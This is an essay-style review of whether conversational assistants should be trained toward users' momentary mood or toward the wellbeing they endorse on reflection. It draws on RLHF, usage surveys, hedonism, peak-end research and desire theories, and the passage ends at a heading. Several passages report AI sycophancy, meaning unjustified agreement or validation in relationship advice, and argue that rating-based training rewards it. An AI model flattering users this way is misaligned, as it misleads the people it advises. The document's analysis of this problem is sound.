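# Should conversational assistants aim at users' momentary mood or at the wellbeing users endorse on reflection?

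## What an assistant can be built to aim at

A conversational assistant is a general-purpose AI system that answers in ordinary language; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. People use them to write, look things up and do their jobs, and some also use them to talk over a bad day. More than 1 billion people now use ChatGPT alone, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Companies that build assistants have to decide what counts as a good reply, because training and testing need a standard. That standard can be how a user feels, or how she rates the reply, moments after reading it. It can also be whether her life goes better over the following weeks, in ways she would endorse after thinking it over.

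Improving users' momentary mood and serving the wellbeing they endorse on reflection often call for the same response. A clear explanation of a tax form pleases users right away, and they still value it at the filing deadline. The two aims are more likely to call for different responses when people talk to an assistant about their relationships, worries and hard decisions.

### How training and testing set the target

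Developers start with a language model, a network trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It can continue a passage but has no particular tendency to be useful. To make it useful, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read candidate replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the preference model, on many thousands of these choices until it can predict fairly well which reply people will pick. The preference model scores any new reply, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring replies.

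Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that training on raters' judgments works well where a rater can see at once that a reply succeeded, for example because it followed the instructions or the code ran. In a conversation about a marriage or a career, the rater sees much less. She judges which response is better within a single session, and nobody asks her again a month later.

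The judge can also be a machine, and the judge can be told to look for something other than what people like. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how the company built artificial conversations in which a user presses Claude to agree about a relationship. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, the company's written statement of how Claude should behave. The same basic method, comparing replies and reinforcing the better ones, can therefore train an assistant toward different targets, depending on what the judge is told to look for.

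Once a company has two trained versions of a product, it can choose between them with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one version or the other and compares what they do. Anderson and colleagues hold that nearly all such tests centre on engagement or personal satisfaction, with measures such as click-throughs, conversation length and the Net Promoter Score, a survey measure of whether customers would recommend a product. That claim is hard to check, because it comes from a position paper and companies seldom publish the criteria behind a launch.

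Companies do have usage figures. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) compared the messages people sent in the latest 28 days with those they sent in their first 28 days, and found that users were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. That number would rise whether a person had found a good tutor or could not stop asking for reassurance.

All this assumes that what users prefer in the moment, which can be measured, is a reliable proxy for what will benefit them over time. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, by a Google team (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), identifies this assumption and calls relying on it too heavily "alignment myopia."

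### Four targets

At least four different things can pass for "the user is happy with it".

| Target | What it is | Typical measure | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | How good or bad the person feels | A self-rating, for instance from 0 to 100 | During the conversation or just after |
| Immediate approval | The person's verdict on a reply | A thumbs-up, or a choice between two replies | At once |
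| Engagement | How much and how often people use the product | Session length, return visits, retention | Continuously, over days to months |
| Reflectively endorsed wellbeing | How well the person's life goes, in ways she approves after informed and unhurried thought | Questionnaires on loneliness, regret or progress toward goals; follow-up interviews | Weeks or months later |

Users can approve of a response that worsens their mood, because approval is a judgment about the text. A programmer who learns from an assistant that a week's work rests on a mistake may feel wretched and still press the thumbs-up. Engagement is behaviour and requires no opinion of the response, and people return to things for many reasons, including habit.

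Researchers who want to study more than one of these aims have to measure over different lengths of time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was on a 0–100 scale. The team measured attachment weekly and psychosocial health over the month. The ratings served as the measure of pleasure, but they are closer to approval, since participants were judging the model and not reporting how they felt. This approval was also unstable, as the lead that warmer models had in the first session had shrunk by more than half by the twentieth.

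Reflectively endorsed wellbeing is the hardest of the four to measure because it involves both how a person's life is going and whether she endorses it on reflection. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by OpenAI and MIT that tracked loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. These measures plausibly capture part of how a person's life is going, but not whether participants, looking back, were glad to have spent the month that way. A person can become less lonely and still wish she had used her evenings differently. Measuring endorsement requires asking her away from the conversation, when she has the relevant facts.

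*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of American chatbot users for Elon University. In it, 51% said they felt lazy or were taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time when they used chatbots, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on them for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. Most users were also positive about what the systems did for them. The same person can hold both views, but a thumbs-up records only the positive one. But people answer pollsters quickly, without much information or time to think, so these misgivings are weak evidence of what they would endorse on reflection.

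### The quarrel

To illustrate the differences, suppose a user has quarrelled with her sister. Every evening she goes over the quarrel with her assistant and asks whether she was right. In reply A, the assistant tells her that she did nothing wrong. In reply B, it comforts her and asks how her sister saw it. The assistant gives her the same kind of reply every night for a month.

These numbers are invented for illustration. On a scale from 0 to 100, her mood just after the talk is 80 with A and 60 with B. Her average daily mood over the next 30 days is 50 with A and 58 with B.

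Both can be true if, for example, the talk affects her mood for one hour of a sixteen-hour waking day. With A she spends that hour at 80, so her other fifteen hours must average 48 for the day to average 50. With B she spends the hour at 60 and the rest of the day at just under 58. A therefore puts her mood 20 points higher than B does for an hour, but leaves her about ten points worse off for the other fifteen, perhaps because she and her sister are still not speaking.

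A developer who scores replies by momentary mood will pick A. Scoring by immediate approval probably favours A too, although a rater with no stake in the quarrel might well prefer B. It is less clear which reply engagement favours. If A leaves the quarrel open, the user has a reason to come back tomorrow, whereas B could end her nightly visits by helping her make up with her sister.

B has the higher 30-day average, but that is still an average of moods. Someone who accepts hedonism, the theory that wellbeing is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience across a life, can choose B on that figure alone, without asking what the user thinks. The average does not show whether she would endorse B. If she were told at the end of the month how both courses would have gone, she might say she was grateful for the question about her sister, or that she had wanted an ally and would have accepted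 an average mood eight points lower to have one.

Assistants do sometimes give replies close to reply A. Anthropic used an automated classifier to look for sycophancy, meaning unjustified agreement, praise or validation, in conversations from March and April 2026. The classifier found it in 9% of the conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. One common form was Claude agreeing outright, from the user's account alone, that the other party was in the wrong. In a stress test built from real conversations, a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. The graders were language models and will have misclassified some cases.

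### How much use is emotional or advisory

The answer depends heavily on whether one counts people or messages.

The best American figures on chatbot use come from the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half use chatbots, and roughly a quarter do so daily. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that one in ten adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% who use them to search for information. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, that one in ten is about a fifth of users. The share of adults who use them for emotional support or advice falls from 20% among those under 30 to 2% among those aged 65 and over, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

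Reported use is higher when the survey question is broader. Of Kirk and colleagues' British participants, 33% had used AI for emotional support, company or social contact in the previous year. Of all participants, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. These people were willing to talk to an AI for a study, which may push the figure up. Kim (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports on a *Washington Post* and Elon University survey of regular AI users in the United States, in which 27% turned to chatbots with personal, emotional or social questions. Half of that group said the conversations made them feel better when they were stressed or upset. That last finding is about momentary mood and doesn't show how they felt the following week.

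In the 2025 data that United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* summarises, only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, but 1.9% of 2.5 billion is still nearly 48 million messages a day. Advice in a looser sense is far more common. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes about half of all messages as "asking" and concludes that people value the product most as an advisor, though "asking" also includes requests for recipes.

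Anthropic used a narrower definition, counting only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do. About 38,000 of 639,000 conversations (6%) qualified. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Questions like the one about the sister therefore make up less than 1% of all conversations with Claude.

The two ways of counting are compatible. Someone who asks for recipes every day and confides in the assistant once a month counts toward Pew's one in ten, but very few of her messages are emotional. Phang and colleagues ran classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones, so an average is a poor guide to the people for whom the choice of target matters most.

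Emotional use seems to be growing, and much of it happens on general-purpose assistants. On Reddit's ChatGPT forum, the share of posts about emotional support or therapy from ChatGPT rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026). Forum posts reflect what people find worth posting, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. One explanation, from *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), is that people arrive with a task, mention something personal along the way, find the response rewarding and come back for more. Few set out to find a companion chatbot, a system offered mainly for friendship, romance or emotional company. In the British sample, too, far more people had used general-purpose systems for emotional purposes than dedicated companions.

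When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans how chatbots affect their happiness and relationships, the most common answer was that chatbots neither help nor hurt. People may be poor at noticing slow changes in themselves, but this answer is a reason not to assume that every chat has a lasting effect.

### Four answers, and what divides them

One view is that an assistant should respond to how users feel and what they want now, since users usually know their own situations better than anyone who designs for them. Another is that it should serve what users would approve of after informed and unhurried thought. This second view relies on a version of desire theory, which holds that wellbeing is getting what one wants, corrected for ignorance and haste. People who accept an objective list theory think that friendship, knowledge and some other things are good for people whether or not they want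 or enjoy them, so an assistant should give weight to the bond between the sisters even if the user has stopped caring about it. Critics argue that developers should not make users' wellbeing a target at all, because doing so invites paternalism, the steering of people's choices for their own good.

These positions do not divide neatly into support for A and support for B. A hedonist who considers the whole month chooses B. A critic of wellbeing targets may dislike both replies, A because it gives a verdict based on one side of the story, and B because the user did not ask for help seeing her sister's side.

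Some of the disagreement is about facts. If training on approval and engagement seldom produces replies like A, or if pleasant conversations do add up to better months, then following users' present feelings does them little harm. If neither is true, the people who want a longer horizon have a strong case, but they still need evaluations that return to the same users after weeks and check whether the month went well overall, not just whether each evening did. They also face a problem that more data may not solve, because an assistant that talks to someone every night can change what she approves of. Her approval at the end of the month would then be partly a result of the assistant's influence.

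## The case for responding to how users feel and what they want now

The user who has quarrelled with her sister knows how the day has felt, how the two of them usually fall out and make up, and whether she wants advice tonight or only company. Her assistant has only a few hundred words from one side of the quarrel. There is therefore a strong case for taking her at her word if she asks for reassurance.

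People make mistakes about what caused a feeling and how long it will last, but they are rarely wrong about whether they feel bad. A developer who decides that a user would be better off if the assistant asked about her sister is relying on a theory about people in general, which may be right on average but wrong about that user.

Comfort is also worth having for its own sake. Someone lying awake the night before an operation is better off calm than frightened, even if being calm doesn't affect the operation. Many conversations with chatbots may also have no lasting effect, given how many of Pew's respondents thought that chatbots neither help nor hurt their happiness. If a conversation has no lasting effect, an assistant can only improve how the user feels during it.

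Developers also have practical reasons to rely on immediate ratings, which come in huge numbers, within seconds, from the person concerned. A questionnaire sent a month later reaches fewer people, and events in the meantime, such as a new job or a bout of flu, also affect their answers. Users have little reason to give a thumbs-up to a reply they disliked, whereas someone reflecting on her life for a researcher may give the answer she thinks a sensible person would give.

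Suppose a user who is upset with her sister writes that she just needs someone on her side tonight, and the assistant asks how her sister saw it. The user is an adult and her request was harmless. An assistant that withholds what she wants without saying why is managing her, which critics of wellbeing targets call paternalism.

Some people want praise even when they know it is flattery. In *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*, Caddy (2026) describes finding AI's constant praise annoying and then meeting people who love it. The person quoted in the headline recognizes the flattery and enjoys it anyway. Interviews like these cannot show how common this taste is, but they are evidence against the assumption that anyone who enjoys sycophancy has been fooled by it.

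These arguments support different targets. A novelist who asks for brutal criticism of a draft wants something that will make her feel worse, and an assistant scored on her mood would soften it. Respect for her judgment is a reason to give her what she asks for, while the value of comfort is a reason to make her feel better, based on a hedonist theory of wellbeing.

### Pleasure added up over time

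Jeremy Bentham set out the classic modern version of hedonism in 1789. He thought we could compare actions by adding up the pleasures and pains each would bring, taking into account how intense they are, how long they last, and how likely they are to lead to further pleasures or pains. He also believed that pleasure and pain govern what people do, but a present-day hedonist about wellbeing need not accept that. She can agree that people want all sorts of things and claim only that a life goes well for the person living it to the extent that it feels good.

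Hedonists usually define pleasure broadly. Fred Feldman, an American philosopher, treats it as the attitude of being pleased about something, so quiet relief at having made up with a sister counts just as a thrill does. Roger Crisp of Oxford is another prominent defender of hedonism.

Economists borrowed the word "utility" from Bentham, but most came to use it for the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this decision utility and distinguish it from experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience feels. They illustrate the difference with a man with profound amnesia who has two toasters. When one gives him an electric shock, he gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten and is as likely to use that toaster as the other.

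His gasp is good evidence of how he feels, but his choice of toaster is worthless as evidence. Similarly, a user's statement that she feels better describes her experience, while a return visit to the assistant is a choice, so the claim that immediate signals are honest is much stronger for her statement.

The same paper gives a precise way of getting from moments to a total. Its basic unit is instant utility, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a moment as the person reports it at the time. The total for a longer stretch has to satisfy three conditions:

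- Adding a period that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged.
- Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of the stretch with a better part raises the total, whatever came before or after.

Kahneman and colleagues prove that these conditions hold exactly when the total ranks experiences by

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never falls as u rises and gives a neutral moment the value zero. Every minute has equal weight. It makes no difference whether the good hours come first or last, only how many there are and how good they are. The third condition looks doubtful at first, since a walk is less pleasant after a morning of tennis. But the tiredness already shows up in how the walk feels, so the formula does not need to count it again.

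A developer aiming at users' mood just after the conversation would pick A, the plain reassurance, which scores 80 to B's 60. Aiming at the total over 30 days would favour B, whose daily average of 58 adds up to 1,740, compared with 1,500 for A's average of 50. Hedonism counts pleasure over a whole life, so it doesn't support maximising mood at one moment. If B's advantage lasted beyond the month, the gap between the totals would widen.

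The result assumes that every point on the mood scale is worth the same, which could be wrong, since people may use the scale unevenly. But A gains 20 points for one hour and loses almost ten for fifteen hours, so it comes out ahead only if a point between 60 and 80 is worth more than seven times as much as a point between 48 and 58.

It is easier to defend A by changing the facts. Twenty extra points for one hour equal about one and a third extra points for fifteen hours. If nightly reassurance lowered her mood during the rest of the day by less than that, a hedonist would have to prefer A. The hedonist case therefore depends on after-effects that would be very hard to detect in one person, since she might easily rate her mood 55 one day and 60 the next for no reason.

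### What people remember of it

Asking someone at the end of a month how it felt is simpler than recording her mood all day for the whole month. But her answer, which Kahneman and colleagues call remembered utility, differs systematically from the total of her moods over that time.

In the best-known demonstration, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues' *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993), volunteers held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenter gradually raised the temperature to 15 °C, which still hurt. Half the volunteers did the long trial first. After both trials, the volunteers chose which one to repeat. Of the 32 people in the main experiment, 69% chose the long one, even though it added 30 seconds of pain to everything in the short one.

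The choice depended on how the trial ended. Of the 21 volunteers who recorded a clear drop in pain during the last 30 seconds, 17 preferred the long trial, compared with only five of the 11 who noticed little change. This fits the peak-end rule, by which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its final one, and its length hardly matters. Most volunteers still correctly identified the longer trial, and people who see two such pain records side by side on paper almost always choose the shorter one.

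In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested whether a less painful ending changes how patients remember the procedure. For a random half of 682 patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what had come before. These patients later rated the discomfort of the whole procedure 4.4 out of 10, against 4.9 for the others. The evidence for an effect on behaviour is weaker. Over about five years, 53% of them came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. That difference could be chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history and colonoscopy findings.

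Memory is still a partial guide to how people felt. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (2022), Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues pooled 174 results and found that the average of an experience's peak and end has a correlation of 0.58 with people's later judgments. The average of all the moments does about as well, and duration has essentially no effect. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (2025), Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues compared 1,889 people's reports during daily life with their later summaries. Peaks and endings had too much influence outside the laboratory as well, although how much depended on how the researchers worded the question.

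Neglecting duration makes memory a poor guide for choosing between A and B, because A's advantage is intense and brief while its drawback is mild and long. Suppose the user rates her month straight after the thirtieth talk and follows the peak-end rule exactly. With A, her best and last moments are both at 80, so she remembers the month as an 80, compared with a 60 for B. Looking back, she prefers A, though the month with A contained less good feeling. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that such duration neglect helps explain why some addicts do not regret their addiction.

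Defenders of immediate signals are right that a rating made in the moment avoids the distortions of memory, which may still affect a later answer that looks more considered. But they need ratings from many moments, including those when the user is not talking to the assistant.

### Reading feelings from words, voices and faces

A machine can capture more of those moments by estimating feelings without asking. Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named this field affective computing in the 1990s. Early systems predicted emotions by combining features that programmers chose, such as the pitch of a voice. Neural networks later learned the useful features from labelled examples. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest systems as language models that also take in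 sound and images and can explain their guess in a sentence.

Every system needs a way to describe emotions. Some use the psychologist Paul Ekman's list of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Others place a feeling on continuous scales, chiefly valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (sluggish to keyed up). Valence is the closest to what hedonists care about.

A simple method for text is to look up each word in a dictionary of pleasantness ratings and average them. For voice, a neural network trained on recorded speech estimates the same scales from the sound. Face-reading systems classify the expression in a photograph or track how it changes through a video. A large language model can skip the intermediate scores and name an emotion directly.

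Accuracy at recognizing emotion depends heavily on the material. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-audio on three collections of speech. It was right up to 91% of the time on acted clips whose sentences were written to express one of six emotions. On dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, with seven possible labels, it scored 60–61% from the transcript alone and only 54–58% with the audio added. On transcripts of people giving unscripted opinions in online videos, it scored about 54%. That is less impressive than it looks next to the 17% expected from guessing at random among six labels, because always guessing the most common label would score higher than 17%.

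GPT-audio also made more errors when words and voice disagreed. Each standard deviation of extra mismatch raised the odds of an error by 15% to 25%, depending on the collection. Someone who says in a flat voice that she is fine shows this mismatch, and an assistant would have reason to get her mood right.

These tests also score systems against labels that may not match what the person felt. The correct answer for an acted clip is the emotion the script called for, whatever the actor felt, and for the online videos it is the emotion annotators thought they detected. Wu and colleagues likewise describe facial expression recognition as identifying observable expressions. Systems that use heart rate, brain activity or sweat are meant to detect what a person is experiencing, but their developers often check them against participants' own reports. A classifier trained on such reports is a substitute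 for asking people how they feel, and its output is no reason to overrule their answer.

Even a perfect emotion reader would supply only u(t), and only while the user is talking. In the quarrel example, its readings would be 80 and 60, which favor A. An assistant rewarded for happier readings would also treat all sadness as a fault to correct. If a man were sad while writing a eulogy for his father, the assistant would have an incentive to steer him away from the subject, even though he wants to stay with it.

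Covert emotion reading is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the case for responding to present feelings, much of which depends on the user's authority to say how she feels and what she wants. A developer who uses a classifier to score her voice instead of listening to her request takes that authority away from her.

### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick attacked the idea that pleasure is all that matters. In 1974 he asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. They would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. If they would refuse even when the machine offers more pleasure than reality does, they seem to care about something besides how life feels.

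Most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put the scenario to 79 students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. For decades philosophers treated this reaction as close to a refutation of hedonism.

Hedonists reply that a preference for reality does not show that reality is good for people. Most people also want money, but that does not show that money is good in itself. The argument works only if the best explanation of the preference is that contact with reality makes a life better, and hedonists have offered other explanations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* also reports that about a third of those who chose reality in Weijers's study gave reasons that ignored the rules of the story, such as that the machine might break down. Professional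 philosophers have been no better at following those rules.

Another explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested it by asking participants to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and then to choose whether to leave. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87% chose to stay when real life would be a maximum-security prison, and half chose to stay when it would be the life of a millionaire in Monaco. These figures are rough, with only 24 people in each version, and leaving the machine also meant losing everyone they knew. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, adds risk aversion to the list of biases.

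In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tried to remove status quo bias in both directions. His participants advised a stranger, Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and who had enjoyed the machine half far more. Of these participants, 55% recommended the machine, compared with 16% who would plug in under Nozick's wording. Weijers attributes about 16 points of that rise to cleaning up the wording, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to Boris having already lived half his life in the machine. Status quo bias is therefore real, but it probably explains less than half of the change.

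Relationships seem to explain some of the rest, since part of wanting reality is wanting to be with the actual people in it. In the same 2018 work, 42% of 140 American adults said that accepting a place in a machine would be best for them. In a second group, who were also told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% said so.

Weijers's experiments show that many people would trade reality for enough pleasure, but these people may still value reality, because his machine offered a far more enjoyable life than the real one. Rowland therefore told 81 people that Boris would be just as happy in either life, and 73 said he should choose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. That is a flaw, but Rowland also asked people to explain their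 choices, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

Crisp, though a hedonist himself, poses a similar comparison between two lives that feel identical from the inside, one real and one in a machine. Hedonists have two answers to it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that people are letting morality influence their judgment: the real novelist and scientist does something for others, so her life seems better, but that does not make it better for her. The other answer is that choosing the real life gives up no pleasure, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it. The choice then reveals only that people have some doubt. Both answers are reasonable, but neither gives non-hedonists much reason to become hedonists.

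To apply the identical-lives comparison to the quarrel, suppose that A and B led to exactly the same moods for the rest of the user's life, but that with A she went on believing, falsely, that her sister had been entirely to blame. An ordinary hedonist has to say that the two lives are equally good for her. Feldman describes a variant of hedonism in which pleasure counts for more when what a person is pleased about is true, and under that variant B is better. But accepting this variant means giving up the claim that only how a life feels can make it go well, which is the claim Nozick set out to attack.

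## The case for what users would endorse on reflection

Many people would rather know the truth about a quarrel than feel better believing a false version of it. Desire theorists can explain this more easily than hedonists can, because they hold that wellbeing is getting what one wants, and these people want the truth. They can also readily answer Nozick's experience machine, since most people want an actual friend and the machine supplies only the experience of having one.

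In 1986, the Oxford philosopher James Griffin gave the example of Sigmund Freud, who, dying and in pain, refused any drug stronger than aspirin because he would rather think in torment than lose the ability to think clearly. A hedonist has to say either that clear thought gave Freud enough pleasure to outweigh the pain, or that he chose the worse life for himself. Griffin thought Freud understood the trade-off and got what was better for him.

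If desire theory is right, a developer who wants to serve users has to find out what they want. Most desire theorists would resist relying on thumbs-up ratings for this, because people often want things by mistake.

### From wants to informed wants

According to the simplest desire theory, a person benefits whenever any of her desires is fulfilled, even if she never learns of it, and the stronger the desire, the more she benefits.

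In 1984, Derek Parfit described a case that challenges the view that every satisfied desire makes a life better. Someone injects you with an addictive drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose. The dose gives you no pleasure, but you will never run out. On this view, the injection improved your life. By the same reasoning, an assistant that left a user craving reassurance every evening and then supplied it would benefit her each time she received it.

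One remedy is to count only what Parfit called global desires, which are about how a long stretch of life, or the whole of it, goes. Hardly anyone would choose a life of craving a drug and getting relief every day over a life without the drug.

Global desires can rest on ignorance, as smaller ones do. The American philosopher Peter Railton imagined a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he doesn't know it, and milk would make him feel worse. He needs clear fluids, which don't appeal to him.

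The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires in 1979, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy". A person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, at times when they can affect her, while nobody praises or blames her for what she wants. Brandt called a desire rational if it survived this process. A woman who avoids all dogs because one bit her when she was four might lose the aversion after enough thought about how dogs usually behave. Brandt leaned toward happiness as the measure of welfare, partly because desires change so much over a lifetime that he saw no sensible way to add up their satisfaction. But other philosophers took up the idea that desires need to be tested against facts.

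Vividness is a doubtful part of the test. Allan Gibbard pointed out that a person who pictured vividly enough what goes on inside her fellow diners' bodies might never enjoy eating in company again, but this would hardly show that dinner with friends is bad for her. Griffin emphasized understanding instead. He counted the desires a person would have if she appreciated the true nature of what she wants. Her desire for fame, for example, counts if she would still want fame knowing what being famous is like.

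Railton made a further change in 1986. He gave Lonnie an adviser, Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie himself with complete and vivid knowledge of his own body, mind and circumstances, and who makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus isn't asked what he would like to drink. His question is what he would want Lonnie to want, given the state Lonnie is in. The three theories can be set side by side:

- Simple desire theory: X is good for a person if she wants X.
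- Informed-desire theory: X is good for her if she would want X once she understood the facts.
- Railton's adviser theory: X is good for her if her fully informed self would want her actual self to want X.

The quarrel shows why the third differs from the second. A fully informed version of the user already knows how her sister saw things, so she has no desire to ask. But she might well want the actual user, who doesn't know, to ask.

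### Desires about desires

People sometimes want things they would rather not want, and ignorance is only one reason. In a 1971 paper on free will, Harry Frankfurt described an addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants the second desire to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt called this last desire a second-order volition. The addict takes the drug anyway, and Frankfurt thought the addict could reasonably say that he had acted against his own will.

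Frankfurt compared an unwilling addict with one who is glad to be addicted and a third who has no view about which of his desires should win. A record of how often they took the drug could look the same for all three. Return visits to an assistant also don't show whether users endorse the habit. One user may happily open the app each night, while another opens it wishing she would ring her sister instead. Frankfurt's distinction applies to her even if she isn't addicted, and some of the chatbot users who told Elon University's pollsters that they were growing overly dependent may be like her.

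But Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and it is unclear why it should override the others. A woman brought up to think that rest is laziness may wish she never wanted an afternoon off, and a man brought up to be ashamed of being gay may wish he were not attracted to men. Granting either wish could make the person's life much worse. Frankfurt later answered that what matters is whether the person endorses a desire wholeheartedly, but people can also wholeheartedly endorse desires that come from prejudice.

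It seems better to treat desires about desires as open to correction, like any other desires. If the woman's wish to give up rest would fade once she saw where it came from and what she loses by it, it is weak evidence of what is good for her. Reflective endorsement requires a person to evaluate her own wants and to know the relevant facts when she does.

### Could anyone be fully informed?

Railton's adviser knows everything relevant to every life Lonnie could lead. David Sobel argued in 1994 that such an adviser may be impossible, because some of this knowledge comes only from living the life. A childless person who reads a thorough report on parenthood still lacks knowledge that matters in deciding whether to have children.

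The adviser might instead live each life in turn, but her memories of the earlier lives would change what the later ones are like. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who has never known what the surrounding society offers, which nobody can experience while remembering the alternatives. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and get all the memories back at the end, but Sobel saw no reason to trust the judgment of someone who had just recovered dozens of lifetimes at once. She might also find an ordinary human life so limited that she would prefer her actual self not to go on living, much as some people say they would rather die than survive severe brain damage.

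Connie Rosati added in 1995 that what people can appreciate depends on what they are like. A quiet life in one village looks different to a contented person and to a restless one, and no one can have both temperaments at once to compare the two views. If a user did change enough to appreciate every possible life, it is unclear why her new wishes should carry any authority for the person she used to be.

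Defenders have replied that the adviser is an idealization, like the frictionless surfaces engineers reason about. Asking what you would want if you knew more can be useful even if there is no answer to what you would want if you knew everything. This reply works when a few facts settle the choice. Lonnie needs to learn only one fact about dehydration, and he doesn't need to experience life among the Amish to understand it. Sobel's objection keeps much of its force for choices such as whether to have children, where the person would need to know what a different life would be like.

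Other theories require less idealisation. The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner held in 1996 that information is relevant to a person's wellbeing when having it would change how she feels about her life. His own theory is about happiness that people endorse, and he rejected desire theory. Rosati herself proposed a test in 1996 based on ordinary good conditions for thinking: the person is awake, sober and calm, reasons properly, and isn't overlooking information within easy reach. She used it to decide which further idealisations a person has reason to respect, but it is also a workable standard on its own for everyday decisions.

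The modest test of what users would endorse when calm and aware of the obvious facts will miss some errors, because people in that state can still be wrong. Somebody also has to decide which facts are relevant, and a developer who chooses them can bias the answer. Still, most of what goes wrong in a late-night conversation about a sister comes from haste, anger and missing information, which the test does address.

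A developer who relies on endorsement might think that a user's wellbeing consists in getting what the user would endorse, or only that endorsement is good evidence about wellbeing, whatever wellbeing turns out to be. Sobel's and Rosati's arguments threaten the first claim far more than the second. A hedonist can also accept the second claim, provided the user has a daily record of how she felt and doesn't have to rely on the distorted memories that Kahneman and colleagues found.

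### What a rating leaves out

Anderson and colleagues apply this kind of thinking to training. They define wellbeing broadly, as how well an interaction supports a person's functioning and how her life turns out over the longer run, without committing to a philosophical theory. They argue that ratings collected within a session fail as a guide whenever what people want to hear differs from what serves them.

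The argument is roughly that, in conversations about relationships or hard decisions, raters tend to prefer the reply that feels supportive. Agreement feels supportive, so training rewards it, and the model learns to treat sympathy for a person and agreement with her views as the same thing. The consequences appear weeks later, if anyone observes them at all, and it is hard to know which reply to reward for them. If a user discusses a quarrel with her sister every day for thirty days and they then make up, any of the thirty conversations could have helped, or none of them. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and it leads developers back to whatever signal is plentiful.

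The paper's example is a user who keeps asking about ambiguous signals from someone she is attracted to. The assistant tells her that the other person is probably just busy. This reply is kind and may be true, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Ratings of individual replies would not reflect that harm.

This is a good argument that immediate approval is an incomplete target, but a weaker one for reflective endorsement in particular, because a hedonist who adds up pleasure over a month could accept all of it. Anderson and colleagues come closer to desire theory in their choice of outcomes, which include less regret and steady progress toward the user's own goals. They also want users to choose a coaching mode for themselves and be free to overrule it.

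Their comparison with a therapist fits that position better than their comparison with a parent. They point out that a diligent parent doesn't hand over sweets at every request, and that a trained therapist doesn't accept every story a client tells. A parent may overrule a child whether or not the child ever agrees. An adult who goes to a therapist, however, has given the therapist permission to question her. The case for endorsement rests on that kind of permission, so it wouldn't justify an assistant that acted like the parent.

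### What developers say they aim for

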